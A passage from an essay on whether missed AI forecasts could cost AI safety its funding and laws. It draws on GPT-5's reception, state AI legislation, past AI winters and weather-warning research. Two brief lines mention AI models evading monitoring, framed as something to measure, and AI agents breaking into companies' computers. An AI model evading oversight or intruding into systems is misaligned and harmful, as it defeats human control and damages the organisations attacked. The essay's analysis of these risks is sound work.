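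Giving probabilities is one way to keep making forecasts without overstating them. LeClerc and Joslyn at the University of Washington studied how false alarms affect trust in warnings (Insurance Journal, *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015). They had people decide whether to treat roads with salt, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Adding the probability of freezing temperatures to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice, whereas slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference.

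### GPT-5 as a partial test

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users thought it was a smaller advance than they had expected, and some complained so much about losing the previous model that OpenAI brought it back.

Officials in Washington quickly drew a larger conclusion. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". This was the third step of the feared sequence, and it came before any of the famous deadlines had passed.

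The evidence did not support Sacks and Krishnan. METR estimated that GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that took skilled people 2 hours and 17 minutes. That was roughly in line with the earlier trend, so people were disappointed mostly because they had expected more. Progress in 2026 was fast enough that forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier again. Sacks and Krishnan had drawn a confident conclusion about the future of AI from very little evidence, which was the mistake they accused others of making.

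Safety legislation also survived. Less than eight weeks after GPT-5 appeared, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December. That month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but Illinois passed a stricter one in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

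The congressional elections of November 2026 went well for supporters of such laws. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong federal legislation is now much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. It also says that AI decided few races outside some local contests. Candidates talked mainly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which depends on when AGI arrives.

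AI safety therefore kept its donors and its laws through this episode, but the test was fairly easy because no major forecast had reached its date and the disappointment lasted only a few months. A long slowdown that began before 2027 and continued after it would be a clearer test.

### The earlier conditions applied to AI safety

The earlier funding collapses hurt AI most where a few people controlled the money, where nobody outside the laboratory wanted the results, where researchers set exact dates for vaguely defined abilities, and where one label covered very different work.

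AI safety is highly vulnerable to a few funders changing their minds. A new leader at Coefficient Giving who doubted AI safety as Jack Schwartz doubted AI could do more damage than many hostile articles. A missed forecast alone is less dangerous, because the current leadership does not justify most of its grants by short timelines.

Outside demand for AI safety work varies by type. Governments use tests for dangerous abilities, companies that have suffered an attack need investigators, and Illinois will soon require large developers to pay for audits. These users would still want the results if a forecast failed, just as the Pacific Fleet still wanted its planning system when DARPA lost confidence in AI. Research on controlling superintelligence has no comparable users yet and would probably lose the most support.

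Many popular forecasts combine an exact year with a vaguely defined ability. "AGI by 2027" has the same weakness as "machine intelligence by 1980", because people can't agree on whether it has happened. Some forecasters have avoided this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, defines an automated coder in terms of a choice that a company could face.

More importantly, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were predicting the success of their own field, so a miss suggested that they and their colleagues had failed. Safety researchers who predict rapid progress are usually predicting the success of AI companies. If the companies take longer, the researchers have misjudged the timing of the danger, but they haven't failed at their own work and have more time to do it. OpenAI's four-year plan for its superintelligence team was closer to the old kind of overpromising, because it was about what safety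 researchers would achieve.

The label "AI safety" covers research on rogue superintelligence, biological weapons, hacking and chatbots that harm teenagers. Researchers studying chatbot harms could therefore suffer for someone else's failed forecast, as ICOT's engineers suffered for other people's exaggerated fears of Japan. Some governments have already dropped the label. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute removed "safety" from its name that June. Unlike the renaming that Drew McDermott imagined, these changes came before any collapse and reflected new political priorities, not failed forecasts.

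### Three possible futures

#### Progress slows

If AI progress slows, forecasts for 2027 and perhaps 2030 will be proven wrong publicly. Conditional claims like Russell's, about what would happen if AI reached a certain ability, will remain untested, so he could still make the same argument in 2035.

Some reduction in spending would then be reasonable, since donors would have less reason to hurry. But they might cut far more than the evidence justified, as American agencies did when they largely abandoned machine translation for two decades. Safety researchers would have more time to solve difficult problems, which is a reason to keep paying those who can use it. Existing AI systems could still hack computers, so work on that threat would lose little of its value.

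#### Progress continues but the harm does not come

This would vindicate the people who predicted rapid progress and embarrass many of those who predicted disaster. It is also the hardest case for conditional claims, because critics can say that AI reached the stated ability and the predicted disaster did not follow.

The damage depends on what people claimed. A safe outcome would prove wrong anyone who said that superhuman AI would certainly kill everyone, but someone who gave it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would have considered a safe outcome 90% likely. A donor who had equally trusted that person and a sceptic who said 1% should, after a safe outcome, still give the 10% estimate a 48% chance of being the better one.

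Safety work might also have prevented the harm. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the Year 2000 problem had been a false alarm. AI safety could face the same difficulty, because the public record would look much the same whether researchers had prevented a disaster or there had never been one to prevent.

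Researchers can reduce this problem by making claims about things they can observe before a catastrophe. For example, they can predict that more capable models will sometimes evade monitoring, then measure how often this happens and test whether new safeguards reduce it. If the models behave well even without the safeguards, the researchers should become less worried.

In 2023, effective altruists disagreed about how the public would react in this future. Some expected people to enjoy the benefits of AI and dismiss its critics. Others thought AI would cause enough visible trouble to keep people concerned. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' computers and AI became an election issue, which supports the second view.

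#### AI share prices fall while progress continues

A crash could sharply reduce the donations of AI company shares that safety groups expect. It would not refute either kind of claim, because share prices depend on profits and competition as well as on what AI can do.

Many people would still treat the crash as proof that AI had been hype. Safety groups would then have to explain why the risk was still growing while their income fell. Groups that already held several years of grants in cash would be much better off than those that had expanded in expectation of future gifts. Careful wording would not protect their funding, because a donor whose shares have halved has less to give, whether or not the grantee's forecasts named a date such as 2027.

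### The cost of warning too little

Fear of false alarms can also lead people to give too few warnings. After a series of deadly tornadoes in 2011, a meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings had been false, blamed the false alarms for some of the deaths. The National Weather Service has since reduced false alarms, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters now fail to warn of more tornadoes and give people less time when they do warn them. Simmons and Sutter's figures suggest that this change was not worthwhile, since false alarms and lead times had about equally large effects on casualties.

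People may not weigh false alarms and missed events sensibly. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, asked laboratory participants how much they would pay for warnings of different quality. Participants didn't adjust enough for the different costs of the two errors, and their choices fitted a simple rule that treated both alike. A donor who used that rule would count an unnecessary warning about AI as heavily as a failure to warn of a catastrophe.

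A missed warning about AI could do far more harm, and the mistake may be impossible to correct later. Governments need years to write laws and train inspectors, and researchers need years to develop safeguards. If they wait until everyone agrees that superhuman AI is close, they may not have time to finish. This is a good reason to warn early, but people can do that without sounding certain about the year. A legislator can decide whether AI companies should report serious accidents without a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive, although a donor deciding whether to spend a fortune by 2028 or over twenty years does need one, preferably with probabilities.
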